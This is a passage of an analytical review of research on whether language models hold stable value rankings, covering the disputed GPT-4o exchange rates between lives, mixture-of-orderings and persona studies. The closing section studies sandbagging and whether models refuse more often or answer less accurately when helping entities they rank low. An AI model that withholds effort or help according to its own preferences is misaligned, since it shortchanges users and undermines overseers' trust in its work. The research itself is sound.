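This evidence comes from one small model, and GPT-4o may answer "A" because it is indifferent. But a model can repeat a letter for at least two reasons, and better predictions after averaging don't show which one applies. The reason matters little for inferring a ranking, because averaging puts the outcomes in the right order either way. It matters more for completeness, since a model that picks a letter by default because it can't compare two options has not ranked them as equal. It also matters to users, who normally ask once, with the options in one order.

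### What should a stability test vary?

A good test would change the order and labels of the options, the language, the phrasing and the preceding text, as Mazeika and colleagues did. It would also change the form of the answer by asking for a letter, a rating, or a decision after written reasons, because changes of that kind produced the largest shifts in these studies. The test should combine these changes, since a model might give consistent answers in French and with reversed options, but not with both together. It should also repeat identical prompts to measure noise, and report reversals separately for close and distant outcomes.

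Other changes don't belong in the test because they alter what the model is comparing. In the experiment with delayed money, for example, a model should switch from the later sum to the earlier one if the deadline means the later one would arrive too late. Similarly, in *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked six models to choose among 200 constraints for a story, presented in a new random order each time. The models chose constraints on style 1.78 times as often as constraints on events, and this preference held whether the instructions were neutral or stressed quality or creativity. Under the creativity instructions, however, the models chose constraints on setting 36% more often than under the neutral ones, and constraints on character 29% less often. A writer who is told to be unconventional has a reason to choose differently, so this shift isn't a sign of instability.

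The cues in the Reddit study vary in how much relevant information they add. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator's conduct, and a sensible judge might assign more blame after reading it. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds much less, yet sentences of this kind made the models blame narrators slightly more often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that cues may add information, and that even a change of viewpoint can alter how deliberate an action seems or how close the reader feels to the people involved.

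Asking a model for reasons before its answer is harder to classify. The outcomes stay the same, but the model has more text to work with, and people also change their minds when they think. If a model consistently prefers x when it answers at once and y when it reasons first, one could treat y as its considered preference. But a ranking that holds only after reasoning applies in fewer contexts than one that also holds without it, and *Utility Engineering* computes its utilities from prompts that ask for a single letter.

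Researchers could settle many of these cases before testing any model by showing people both versions of a prompt and asking whether the change gives anyone a reason to choose differently. In a similar check by Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them kept the central conflict. However, a rewritten post could keep the central conflict and still give readers a reason to reach a different verdict.

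## Exchange rates between lives, and the dispute over them

The best-known claim of a stable tradeoff in a language model concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. The eleven countries in their chart, from most to least valued, are Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. A similar chart for religions puts Muslims first and Christians last, with one atheist life worth about ten Christian lives.

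The researchers add that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright, and that the rates appear only in a large-scale analysis of its choices. But the ten-to-one figure comes from a calculation, and GPT-4o may never have had to choose between ten Americans and one Japanese person.

### From choices to a rate

The researchers first choose a set of goods, such as lives in different countries, and a set of quantities. Each outcome combines the two, for example saving 500 people from one country from terminal illness. They ask GPT-4o to choose between pairs of these outcomes and fit a utility to each one, as they did for the list of 500 outcomes. Then they fit a curve for each good X:

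U(N) = a ln N + b.

Since ln 1 = 0, the intercept b is the utility of saving one person. The slope a measures how much the number of people matters. Each doubling of N adds the same amount, a ln 2, so going from one person to two adds as much utility as going from 500 to 1,000.

The exchange rate comes from the quantities at which two curves reach the same utility. Write J for Japan and A for the United States. Setting the two utilities equal and solving for the number of Americans gives

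N_A = N_J^(a_J/a_A) × exp((b_J − b_A)/a_A).

If the slopes are equal, this simplifies to a constant rate of exp((b_J − b_A)/a) American lives per Japanese life. The exponential makes the rate very sensitive to the slope and to the gap between the intercepts.

| Gap between intercepts | Rate at slope 0.4 | Rate at slope 0.5 | Rate at slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 1.15 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 6.8 |

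At a slope of 0.5, halving the gap from 1.15 to 0.58 lowers the rate from about 10 to about 3. If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the number of lives. For example, if the gap is 1.15 and the slopes are 0.5 for Japan and 0.6 for the United States, one Japanese life is worth 6.8 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives are worth 316 American lives, or 3.2 each. The paper says it combines "forward and backward comparisons" into one reciprocal rate for each pair of goods, but doesn't explain how.

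A rate of ten to one can come from a bias that looks fairly ordinary in one-to-one choices. Suppose the slope is 0.5, the gap is 1.15, and each outcome's utility has a variance of 0.5. GPT-4o would then save one Japanese person over one American about 87% of the time. Many people would find that bias less alarming than a willingness to let nine Americans die for one Japanese person. The curves also predict that GPT-4o would choose one Japanese person over five Americans about 64% of the time, which a researcher could test by asking the question many times.

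The direct test is useful because the fitted curves can make a tie-breaker look like a tradeoff. A model that always saves the larger number of people, and favors Japan only when the numbers are equal, would never give up two Americans for one Japanese person. But if the list contains only 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives from each country, the model ranks one American lowest, then one Japanese person, then ten Americans, then ten Japanese people, and so on. If the fitted utilities are evenly spaced, the utility of one Japanese person is halfway between those of one American and ten Americans, and the curves give an exchange rate of the square root of 10, or about 3.2 Americans per Japanese person. If the quantities doubled at each step instead, the same model would get a rate of about 1.4.

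Mazeika and colleagues drop any good whose fitted curve has a mean squared error above 0.05, and they report that the remaining fits are very close. This is a meaningful test, because utilities need not follow a logarithm. But a mean squared error of 0.05 still allows a typical error of about 0.22 in utility, which at a slope of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in the number of lives. Errors at different quantities partly cancel when the researchers fit the whole curve, so the exchange rate should usually be more accurate than that.

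Some rates also depend on quantities that GPT-4o was never shown. Another experiment compared the well-being of named people, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one is a year in full health). The amounts ran from 0.1 to 10 years, so the larger amount in any choice was at most 100 times the smaller. The resulting chart's axis runs from 0.00001 to 1,000, but any rate beyond 100 to 1 requires extending a curve past the amounts tested.

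### A piece of news or a choice?

After the preprint appeared, a critic reran parts of the experiment with the released code and argued that GPT-4o might not be interpreting the question as the researchers intended. The model has to choose which of two states of the world it prefers, but the prompt doesn't specify that choosing one group means letting the other die. A model could therefore treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one.

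The critic came to this idea after seeing GPT-4o-mini choose to receive $30 over saving a Muslim who would otherwise die. In one order of the options, it took the money 68% of the time. When the critic asked for an explanation, the model replied that the money would bring it a tangible benefit and didn't mention that the person would die. The answer is monstrous as a choice, but it is easier to understand as a reaction to news, because people recover from illness every day and strangers rarely hand out $30.

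This example is unreliable. Mazeika, the paper's first author, tried the same prompt and found that GPT-4o-mini saved the person more than 95% of the time. The critic tried again and got two different sets of probabilities for the identical prompt, one favoring the money and the other strongly favoring the person. Mazeika also pointed out that the explanation a model gives after choosing is weak evidence of why it chose.

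The critic's rerun of the whole experiment is much better evidence. The critic used a new template that included the outcome for both groups in each option. For example, 600 Christians might be saved and 500 Muslims die in one option, with the outcomes reversed in the other. The table gives GPT-4o's exchange rates under both templates.

| Exchange rate | Original template | Reframed template |
|---|---|---|
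| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Even with the original template, the rerun gave 6.2 American lives per Japanese life instead of 10. One difference in procedure was that the critic read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from the model instead of estimating them from sampled answers. Mazeika said his team's rates were nearly identical across repeated runs. At a slope of 0.5, the difference between 10 and 6.2 is only 0.24 in utility, so a small change in procedure could produce it.

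The change of template matters more. The order of the three countries and of the three religions stayed the same, but the tradeoffs shrank sharply. Under the original rates, GPT-4o would save one Japanese person over up to six Americans. Under the reframed rates, it would save two Americans over one Japanese person. The preference therefore reverses for every number of Americans from two to six, which is a more serious failure of stability than if it had only weakened.

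The rates by themselves don't show that the reframing made GPT-4o less partial, because a rate falls if the gap between the intercepts narrows or if the slope rises. With equal slopes, a slope about 3.4 times as steep would lower the rate from 6.2 to 1.7 without any change in the gap. The new template puts both numbers into both options, which may just have drawn more attention to how many people would live. Publishing the slopes and intercepts for each template would show which change occurred.

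### The reply and the answer to it

Mazeika replied that the team had designed the prompt this way. They wanted the model to evaluate the state of the world that each observation implied, relative to a baseline, and didn't intend the options to exclude each other. He agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this. He would not expect stating that one group dies to produce exactly the same utilities, because it describes a different state of the world.

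This answers the charge of inconsistency but weakens the headline claim. GPT-4o's rates change with the wording if the two templates are versions of the same question. If they are different questions, both sets of rates could be correct, but the original set measures how GPT-4o evaluates news. Describing the result as a willingness to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life would then be misleading, because a trade means giving up one thing to get another.

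The critic illustrated the difference with malaria. News that someone has survived malaria is good, but if that person is in the United States, it also suggests that the disease may be spreading there, whereas a case in Nigeria is no surprise. A person who values both lives equally could reasonably find the Nigerian news more welcome. An exchange rate calculated from such reactions would make that person look biased against Americans.

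Mazeika objected that the experiment used "terminal illness", which occurs everywhere, so the news has no such implication. The critic had chosen malaria only to make the general problem easy to see, but the objection still has some merit. Terminal illness is no more surprising in the United States than in Japan, and news about an atheist's recovery doesn't seem to imply anything that news about a Christian's would not. The malaria argument could explain part of the gap between Nigeria and the United States, but it is a much weaker explanation for the gap between Japan and the United States.

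Varying the disease could test this explanation. If GPT-4o is reacting to how surprising the illness is, its exchange rates should favor Americans when the disease is common in the United States and rare in Nigeria. If it has a fixed preference for Nigerians, the rates should favor them whatever the disease.

The two also disagreed about the wording behind the published chart. Mazeika said that the team had added the phrase "who would otherwise die" to check that differences in health care weren't distorting the answers. He argued that the prompts with this phrase clearly implied a choice between the groups, and that the phrase had little effect on the sizes of the utilities. The critic found this hard to reconcile with Mazeika's earlier statement that the options were not meant to exclude each other. He or she also pointed out that the released notebook loads the data collected without the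 phrase and produces a plot identical to the published one. Mazeika's next reply did not address this point.

Even if the published version included the phrase, that would not explain the rerun's results. If the phrase made the choice clear, the reframed template should have had little left to clarify, yet it cut the rates for Christians and atheists by a factor of about four. Either the phrase does not clarify the choice as Mazeika thinks it does, or GPT-4o responds strongly to wording changes that leave the choice the same.

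Mazeika also conceded that the models don't have a single utility function, and said his team had found exchange rates much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering. He compared answers given with and without reasoning to slow and fast thinking in human psychology, and argued that both could express real values. On this view, the ten-to-one rate describes the values GPT-4o expresses when it answers without reasoning first. That would still matter wherever a system uses quick answers, but it is a narrower claim than saying GPT-4o has one stable tradeoff.

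### Does "you" mean the model?

A related dispute concerns the claim that GPT-4o is selfish. Mazeika and colleagues report that it values its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI agents above that of some people. The prompt referred to the model as "you" and to the other agents as "an AI agent developed by OpenAI".

The critic ran a smaller version with GPT-4o-mini. The model gave by far the highest value to life years for "you". The value was lower when the prompt added that "you" meant an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture, and much lower when the prompt mentioned only such an assistant. If GPT-4o-mini had understood "you" as itself, the added description should have made little difference. It may instead have answered as if the question were addressed to a person. It is also unclear what a year in full health would mean for a program,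 so a low value for AI systems is no more informative than a high one.

This test used a different model from the one in the published chart, so it doesn't refute the claim about GPT-4o. It does show that researchers should vary how they describe the beneficiary before calling a model selfish.

### Allowing the model to call the options equal

Khan and colleagues raise a different problem in a case study that lets the model declare indifference. Under forced choice, a model that values every life equally still has to choose whom to save. If it always breaks the tie in favor of Japan, its answers when equal numbers of lives are at stake will look the same as those of a model that values Japanese lives more.

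Averaging over both orders of the options cancels a bias toward picking "A", but not a tendency to break ties by country, because the model then picks the same country in both orders. This appears in the data as a firm preference, even if the model would have rated the options equal.

A neutral option can mislead in the other direction. Developers train assistants to avoid ranking groups of people, so a model may answer "equal" even if it favors one group in decisions where nobody asks about fairness. Similarly, job interviewers who sincerely say they treat all candidates alike can have a measurable bias. A neutral answer therefore shouldn't automatically replace the forced one.

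Questions with unequal numbers of people could distinguish these cases. Suppose a model can choose to save ten Americans, save one Japanese person, or say that the two outcomes are equally good. A model that values all lives equally should save the ten. A model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives should be close to indifferent. A model that refuses to rank people by nationality might also choose the neutral option. If it does so because it refuses to weigh lives at all, it should also choose that option when the choice is between ten Americans and one American. Repeating the original question with two, five and twenty Americans would show whether the model's choice changes near ten.

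### What the rate is a rate of

Another commenter accepted the mathematics but doubted the claim drawn from it, that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. Someone who hears this claim might expect GPT-4o to recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person when it advises on a military conflict, to count a Japanese life ten times as much when it compares charities, or to accept ten times as many workplace deaths among American employees if it ran a company. The commenter saw very little evidence in the paper for any of these predictions, and suggested putting GPT-4o into simulated settings of this kind and varying the nationalities.

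Mazeika replied that the logarithmic curves fit very well, so little information is lost in converting utilities to exchange rates. This addresses the possibility that the curves distort the utilities, but not the commenter's main worry, because even a perfect fit to answers to one kind of question doesn't show what the model does when it writes a charity report.

He had a better argument for taking the answers seriously on their own. If a person said they hated people from a certain country, most listeners would worry even if that person had never attacked anyone. People have also made terrible decisions from a distance, without facing the consequences. This is a good reason to investigate whether a model values lives unequally. But the argument doesn't particularly support the number ten, and it holds only if the answers express an attitude toward the people rather than a reaction to news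 about them.

### How the conference version treats the rates

The NeurIPS version of Mazeika and colleagues' paper moves the exchange rates to an appendix, leaving a short summary in the main text that refers to "concerning biases" such as favoring particular populations. The appendix repeats the claim about ten Americans and one Japanese person in the same words, along with the claim that GPT-4o is selfish. The published paper includes neither the results on reasoning that Mazeika had promised nor a version of the experiment with mutually exclusive options.

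The unstated baseline also affects comparisons within one model, although the researchers' new limitations section discusses it mainly as a problem for comparing models. GPT-4o may believe, for example, that patients in Nigeria and in the United States had different chances of surviving anyway, and this could influence its answers even if it valued the patients equally.

### Which parts survive a change of question

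The order of the groups has held up best. Nigeria stayed above Japan and Japan above the United States, and Muslims stayed above atheists and atheists above Christians. If the reframing had shuffled each list at random, both orders would have survived only one time in 36. GPT-4o therefore likely favors some of these groups over others in a way that isn't specific to one template. The evidence is limited because it covers only three groups from each list, one model and two templates. The critic also wasn't sure that a rate of 1.4 could be distinguished from equality, given the noise.

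The estimated tradeoff shrank from about 10 American lives per Japanese life in the paper to 6.2 in the rerun and 1.7 with the consequences spelled out. Mazeika himself expects rates closer to 1 when models reason first. Rerunning the original template on newer models would show whether they give similar answers to it, but any resulting rates could still be read in the same two ways.

A preference for one group can still do harm at an exchange rate of 1.7, or even if it only breaks ties. A system with such a preference that ranks thousands of equally urgent patients would put the other group last every time, even though it would never sacrifice two people to save one.

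## One ranking, several rankings or a role

When a model answers inconsistently, the cause may be noise around a single ranking or a reaction to the prompt. Chawla and colleagues propose a third explanation, that the model may have several rankings, each coherent on its own, and answer from different ones on different runs. Models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from many people's ratings, so it wouldn't be surprising if they ended up with more than one ranking.

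### How coherent orderings produce a cycle

Suppose a model draws on three orderings of A, B and C with equal probability.

| Ordering | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

Each ordering is transitive, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. Ramon Llull described this problem in his thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The earlier example with English, French and Arabic used the same arithmetic, but the language of the prompt determined the ordering. Here the prompt stays the same, so a researcher can't sort the answers by context to recover the three orderings.

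With these three orderings, the majority choices form a cycle only if the model uses each ordering less than half the time. Suppose it uses the first ordering 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. It then chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. The majority choices match the first ordering, so there is no cycle, but the mixture still violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require the model to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

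Some patterns of choice are too cyclic to come from any mixture of rankings. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these three choices. In any mixture of rankings, the probabilities of the three choices therefore add up to at most 2. If a model made each choice 90% of the time, the total would be 2.7, which no mixture could produce.

### Testing for a single ordering

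Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on their four lists of 50 jokes, people in the path of a runaway car, cities and isotopes. The runaway-car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a large experiment on what people think self-driving cars should do. Two of the four prompt variants gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging the jokes.

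To test whether one noisy ordering could explain the answers, the researchers scored each item by its average share of wins against the other 49. They then fitted a curve that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of winning, requiring only that a larger gap never lowers the probability. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and checked whether the real answers violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated ones did.

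They did in nearly every combination of model and task. The result also held within each combination of wording and option order, so it doesn't come from pooling different prompts. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* can fit many violations of the strong form but not a true cycle, so the athlete example is better evidence against the model than the test is. But 50 items form 19,600 triads, and sampling noise will produce some cycles among nearly tied items.

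The violations also vary widely in size. For OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine dilemmas, the average shortfall in probability typically exceeded the simulated shortfall by about 0.09. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was 0.0002, which was statistically significant but makes almost no difference to the model's choices.

### Counting the orderings

To look for several orderings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture model. For each answer, the mixture picks ordering k with probability πₖ. It then flips a fair coin with probability αₖ, to allow for arbitrary answers, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry scores of that ordering. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

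P(x over y) = Σₖ πₖ[αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)Bₖ(x,y)],

where Bₖ(x,y) is the Bradley–Terry probability under ordering k. The researchers allowed up to five orderings and summarized the weights as an effective number,

exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ).

The effective number of orderings is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two orderings have equal weight. Human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas split into orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so their effective number is about 2.6.

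| Chooser | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
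| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

(An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.)

On the Moral Machine dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering that spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The most common human ordering is similar, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The second human ordering spares doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. The human answers come from many people, who can hold different orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers all come from one model, yet they look more divided than the human answers.

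The effective number of orderings is least reliable at its highest values. DeepSeek's is 4.89, close to the maximum of five, so the fit may have used all the available orderings to account for irregularities that had some other cause. When the researchers tested the method on simulated data, it recovered small numbers of orderings well but did worse with five, and it failed when most of the answers were random.

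A model can also fail the earlier test without having several orderings. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B violated strong transitivity by slightly more than GPT-OSS 20B, but the mixture model found one ordering in Gemma's answers and almost four in GPT-OSS's. OLMo 3 7B had relatively large violations on half-lives, and the mixture model again found only one ordering. Something other than a mixture of orderings is probably causing many of these violations.

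The better evidence for the mixture is that it usually predicted answers on held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the answers about jokes and cities nearly fit one ordering, but they also count several orderings for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities. There is little reason to believe in the extra orderings if they don't improve predictions.

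The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a mixture from correlated noise. Suppose a language model gives more weight to youth on some runs than on others. The utilities of a boy and a girl would then rise and fall together, whereas *Utility Engineering* assumes that they vary independently. The language model would have one set of values whose emphasis varies, but a mixture model might describe it as having two orderings. Cycles would help distinguish the two, because normally distributed noise can't produce them even when it is correlated. The item with the higher mean still wins more than half the time.

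The prompts may also explain some of the orderings. The researchers repeated their test for a single ordering within each prompt wording, but they fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all four wordings. If a model ranks jokes one way as a comedian and another way without a role, the mixture could include two orderings that reflect context dependence, each tied to a prompt.

No evidence besides the choices themselves yet confirms that the orderings exist. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for them in models' written reasoning or internal activity. Another test would be to ask the model to choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C in a single reply. If the model with three equal orderings used the same one throughout the reply, its answers would never form a cycle. If it picked a new ordering for each answer, its answers would form a cycle a third of the time. A rate near a third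 would suggest that the orderings don't last beyond a single choice. A rate near zero would be harder to interpret, because the model can read its earlier answers, which may make its later ones consistent with them.

All seven models are also small compared with the leading ones, so the results don't show whether larger models have several orderings. The seven models show no clear trend with size. The two largest have effective numbers of 1.00 and 2.85 on the moral dilemmas.

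### Coherent rankings that aren't values

Gemma 4 31B's answers to "Which city has the greater population?" fit one ranking, and the ranking's scores closely track the true populations. Because the question is about a fact, the ranking expresses a belief. We can't use the fitting procedure to tell beliefs from values, because both produce scores that predict which item the model picks. The wording of the question in *Utility Engineering* is evidence that the ranking there expresses values, but the coherence of the answers is not evidence for this.

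A coherent ranking doesn't require knowledge. OLMo 3 7B's choices between isotopes fit a single ordering, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models that know nothing about half-lives may settle on one uninformative ranking. Models with partial knowledge may instead have several. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the one it uses most. Denver is actually the 19th-largest city in the United States.

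DeepSeek's inconsistent answers about Denver reflect confusion, not a conflict of values. Its many orderings on the moral dilemmas might also reflect confusion. They would be easier to interpret as competing values if each expressed a recognizable moral outlook, as the two main human orderings do. Gemma 3 12B's orderings don't express such outlooks; one, for example, spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

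### Changing the ranking with one sentence

A model can also produce different rankings by playing different roles. To compare models' political leanings with those of real people, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answer as various US politicians. They put a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual forced-choice question and fitted utilities to the answers. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump.

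Noise would have lowered the 0.98, so both of those sets of utilities must be very regular. Llama can evidently produce an orderly ranking for a character it is only imitating. If so, the orderliness of its default ranking can't show that the ranking is its own.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied roles that are mostly not political. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included math problems, stories and harmful requests, and had it choose which task to carry out. They fitted one set of utilities to its default choices and one to its choices in each of six roles, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character called Damien Kross. No two sets correlated above 0.51, and the evil character's set had a correlation of −0.15 with the default.

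These correlations are low partly because the researchers picked roles with dissimilar preferences and described each character's tastes in detail in the prompts. The comparison with the default assistant is more informative. When they added only "You are a helpful assistant", the utilities had a correlation of 0.975 with those from no role prompt, as one would expect if the model without instructions is already playing the assistant.

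### What would make a ranking the model's own?

One possible test of whether the default ranking belongs to the model is whether it persists across roles. An actor who plays a murderer still doesn't want to kill anyone, and would stop if the prop knife turned out to be real. Similarly, if the ranking belongs to the model, some of it should remain when the model plays someone else.

Gilg and colleagues looked for such a remainder inside Gemma. They trained a linear probe to predict the assistant's utilities from the model's internal activity. It outperformed a probe trained on a separate text-encoding model, so it was probably picking up more than the content of the tasks. They then added the probe's direction to the model's activity on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. The chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the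 strength and sign of the change. A random direction had no effect.

This evidence is causal, unlike the probe evidence in *Utility Engineering*, and it suggests that Gemma has an internal signal that works like a utility, at least when it chooses between tasks. The same intervention had no comparable effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, so the finding may not generalize.

The signal changes with the role the model plays. Under the six role prompts, changing the signal moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average, nearly as much as under the default. The assistant's probe also predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, although the assistant's own utilities correlated negatively with them. The model seems to use some of the same mechanisms to value tasks in different roles, even though it values different things in each.

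Gilg and colleagues tested a version of the view that the same underlying agent plays every role. They trained a probe on one role, applied it to another and checked whether its predictions leaned toward the assistant's preferences. The predictions leaned more toward the preferences of the role used for training, and the assistant had no more influence on them than roles such as the mathematician. This is evidence against a default ranking that persists beneath those of the other roles, although linear probes in one model could miss it.

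The assistant role can also weaken when nobody has told the model to play someone else. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models as they played 275 roles. The default assistant was near one end of the main dimension of variation, and characters such as ghosts and bards were toward the other. The researchers then tracked the models' positions on this dimension during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns.

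The models stayed close to the assistant role when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. How close they stayed depended mostly on the user's latest message. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant role.

They measured internal activity and behavior, so it remains unknown whether the ranking of outcomes drifts too. But their results limit what we can conclude from an earlier robustness check, in which Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed stable after pages of software engineering text. Coding is one of the settings where the assistant role holds up best. A harder test would ask the same forced-choice questions at the end of a long conversation with a distressed user.

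The fact that training produced the default ranking doesn't show that the ranking is the model's own, because training also produced the model's ability to imitate Sanders and Trump. Part of the assistant's character also seems to come from people in the web text rather than from the later stage of training. When Lu and colleagues pushed models that had only been through pre-training toward the assistant end of the dimension, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

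The later training still sets the assistant apart by making it the role that appears without a prompt. Training may also change a model more deeply than a prompt does. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist and found that a probe for the default assistant's preferences barely predicted the sadist's, and that a probe for the sadist's preferences barely predicted the assistant's. In a small Llama model, however, the assistant's probe also predicted the preferences of characters that other researchers had trained into the model's weights. Whether a trained role represents preferences in its own way therefore seems to depend on the model or the training method.

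On a more practical view, a ranking belongs to a system if it guides what the system does. The default ranking would then be especially important wherever people use the model without assigning it a role. However, a model's ranking may not guide its behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that elicited preferences don't consistently account for models' behavior in strategic games, even though role prompts give the models distinguishable priorities.

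On this evidence, it is safer to attribute a ranking to a role than to a model. GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives, for example, describe GPT-4o as the default assistant, and a company that gives it another role in the system prompt would have to measure them again. The default ranking still matters, because the assistant is the role most users meet, and its ranking could do harm whether it belongs to the role or the model.

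## Whether stated rankings predict what models do

A model could have a stable ranking that affects only its answers to comparison questions. A value system should also affect the advice a model gives, the requests it refuses and the quality of its work.

Safety researchers care about this link partly because of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model can't sandbag in pursuit of its own preferences unless those preferences influence what it does. The link also matters to users, who might get worse help if a model dislikes their cause.

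### Advice, refusals and accuracy

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested five leading models (Models A to E) from two companies. The researchers chose 72 entities to which a user might donate money and measured each model's ranking of them in two ways. In the first, the model picked the better entity from every possible pair, and the researchers converted its picks into scores with a version of the Elo system for rating chess players. In the second, the model ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer.

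Then, in separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 asked which of two entities to give it to, and another who had won $100,000 asked how to divide it. The researchers also counted how many times they had to repeat the first question before the model answered. Finally, they gave the models 9,427 true-or-false questions from BoolQ, a reading comprehension test. The user said a correct answer would win $1,000 for a named entity. None of the prompts told the models to act on their preferences.

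The table gives rank correlations between each model's pairwise ranking and the other measures. A positive correlation means the model tended to favor the entities it ranked higher.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Advice on $1,000 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Division of $100,000 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
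| Willingness to advise | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| BoolQ accuracy | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Willingness to answer BoolQ | – | – | 0.69 | −0.54 | 0.23 |

(Models A and B never refused a BoolQ question.)

The donation advice followed the rankings very closely, which is not very surprising given how similar the questions are. The researchers measured preferences by asking which entity "has the most positive impact on the world". A model that believed one entity did more good would name it in answer to that question and also recommend it to a donor. The $100,000 prompt even included an instruction to give more money to more useful entities. The advice on $1,000 matched the pairwise rankings slightly better than the models' own direct rankings did, although the direct rankings covered only half of the entities.

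Donors whose priorities differ from a model's preferences would provide a harder test. According to the abstract of the August 2026 version, Slama and colleagues simulated users whose priorities matched or opposed the model's preferences, and all five models gave advice in line with their own preferences. If the models recommended their favorites even to donors with opposing priorities, a belief about impact would explain the advice much less well. But the abstract doesn't give separate results for the two kinds of donor.

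The models also refused more often when the donation question involved entities they ranked lower. Controversy might explain some of this, since an entity that divides public opinion could get a low rating for its impact and also trigger the caution that developers train into assistants. The reasons the models gave are consistent with this. Models C, D and E cited the need to stay neutral in 27–30% of refusals for the lowest-ranked quarter of entities but only 1–2% for the highest-ranked quarter, where they nearly always called the choice a personal decision. For a given average score, the models also refused less often as the gap between the two entities' scores grew, perhaps because one option was clearly better.

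On BoolQ, the results were mixed. Models B and C were more accurate when the money would go to entities they ranked higher, and Model D leaned the other way. Model C's accuracy only ranged from 88.9% to 89.5%, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427, despite a correlation of 0.64. The correlation is high because the researchers averaged over so many questions that even a tiny difference stood out from the noise. Before collecting the data, they had decided that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

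When Model C declined to answer a BoolQ question, it was more likely to object to cheating if the money would go to an entity it ranked low. The user was entering the same competition every time, so a concern about cheating can't fully explain the refusals.

The last test used agents, which are models that can run programs and search the web over many steps. They attempted 53 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 16 cybersecurity challenges from Cybench on behalf of each model's five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked entities. No model's performance differed significantly between the two groups on either benchmark. This is weak evidence against an effect as small as the one on BoolQ. The cybersecurity test had 400 runs per group, so if a model solved 80% of the tasks, a simple comparison of the groups would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

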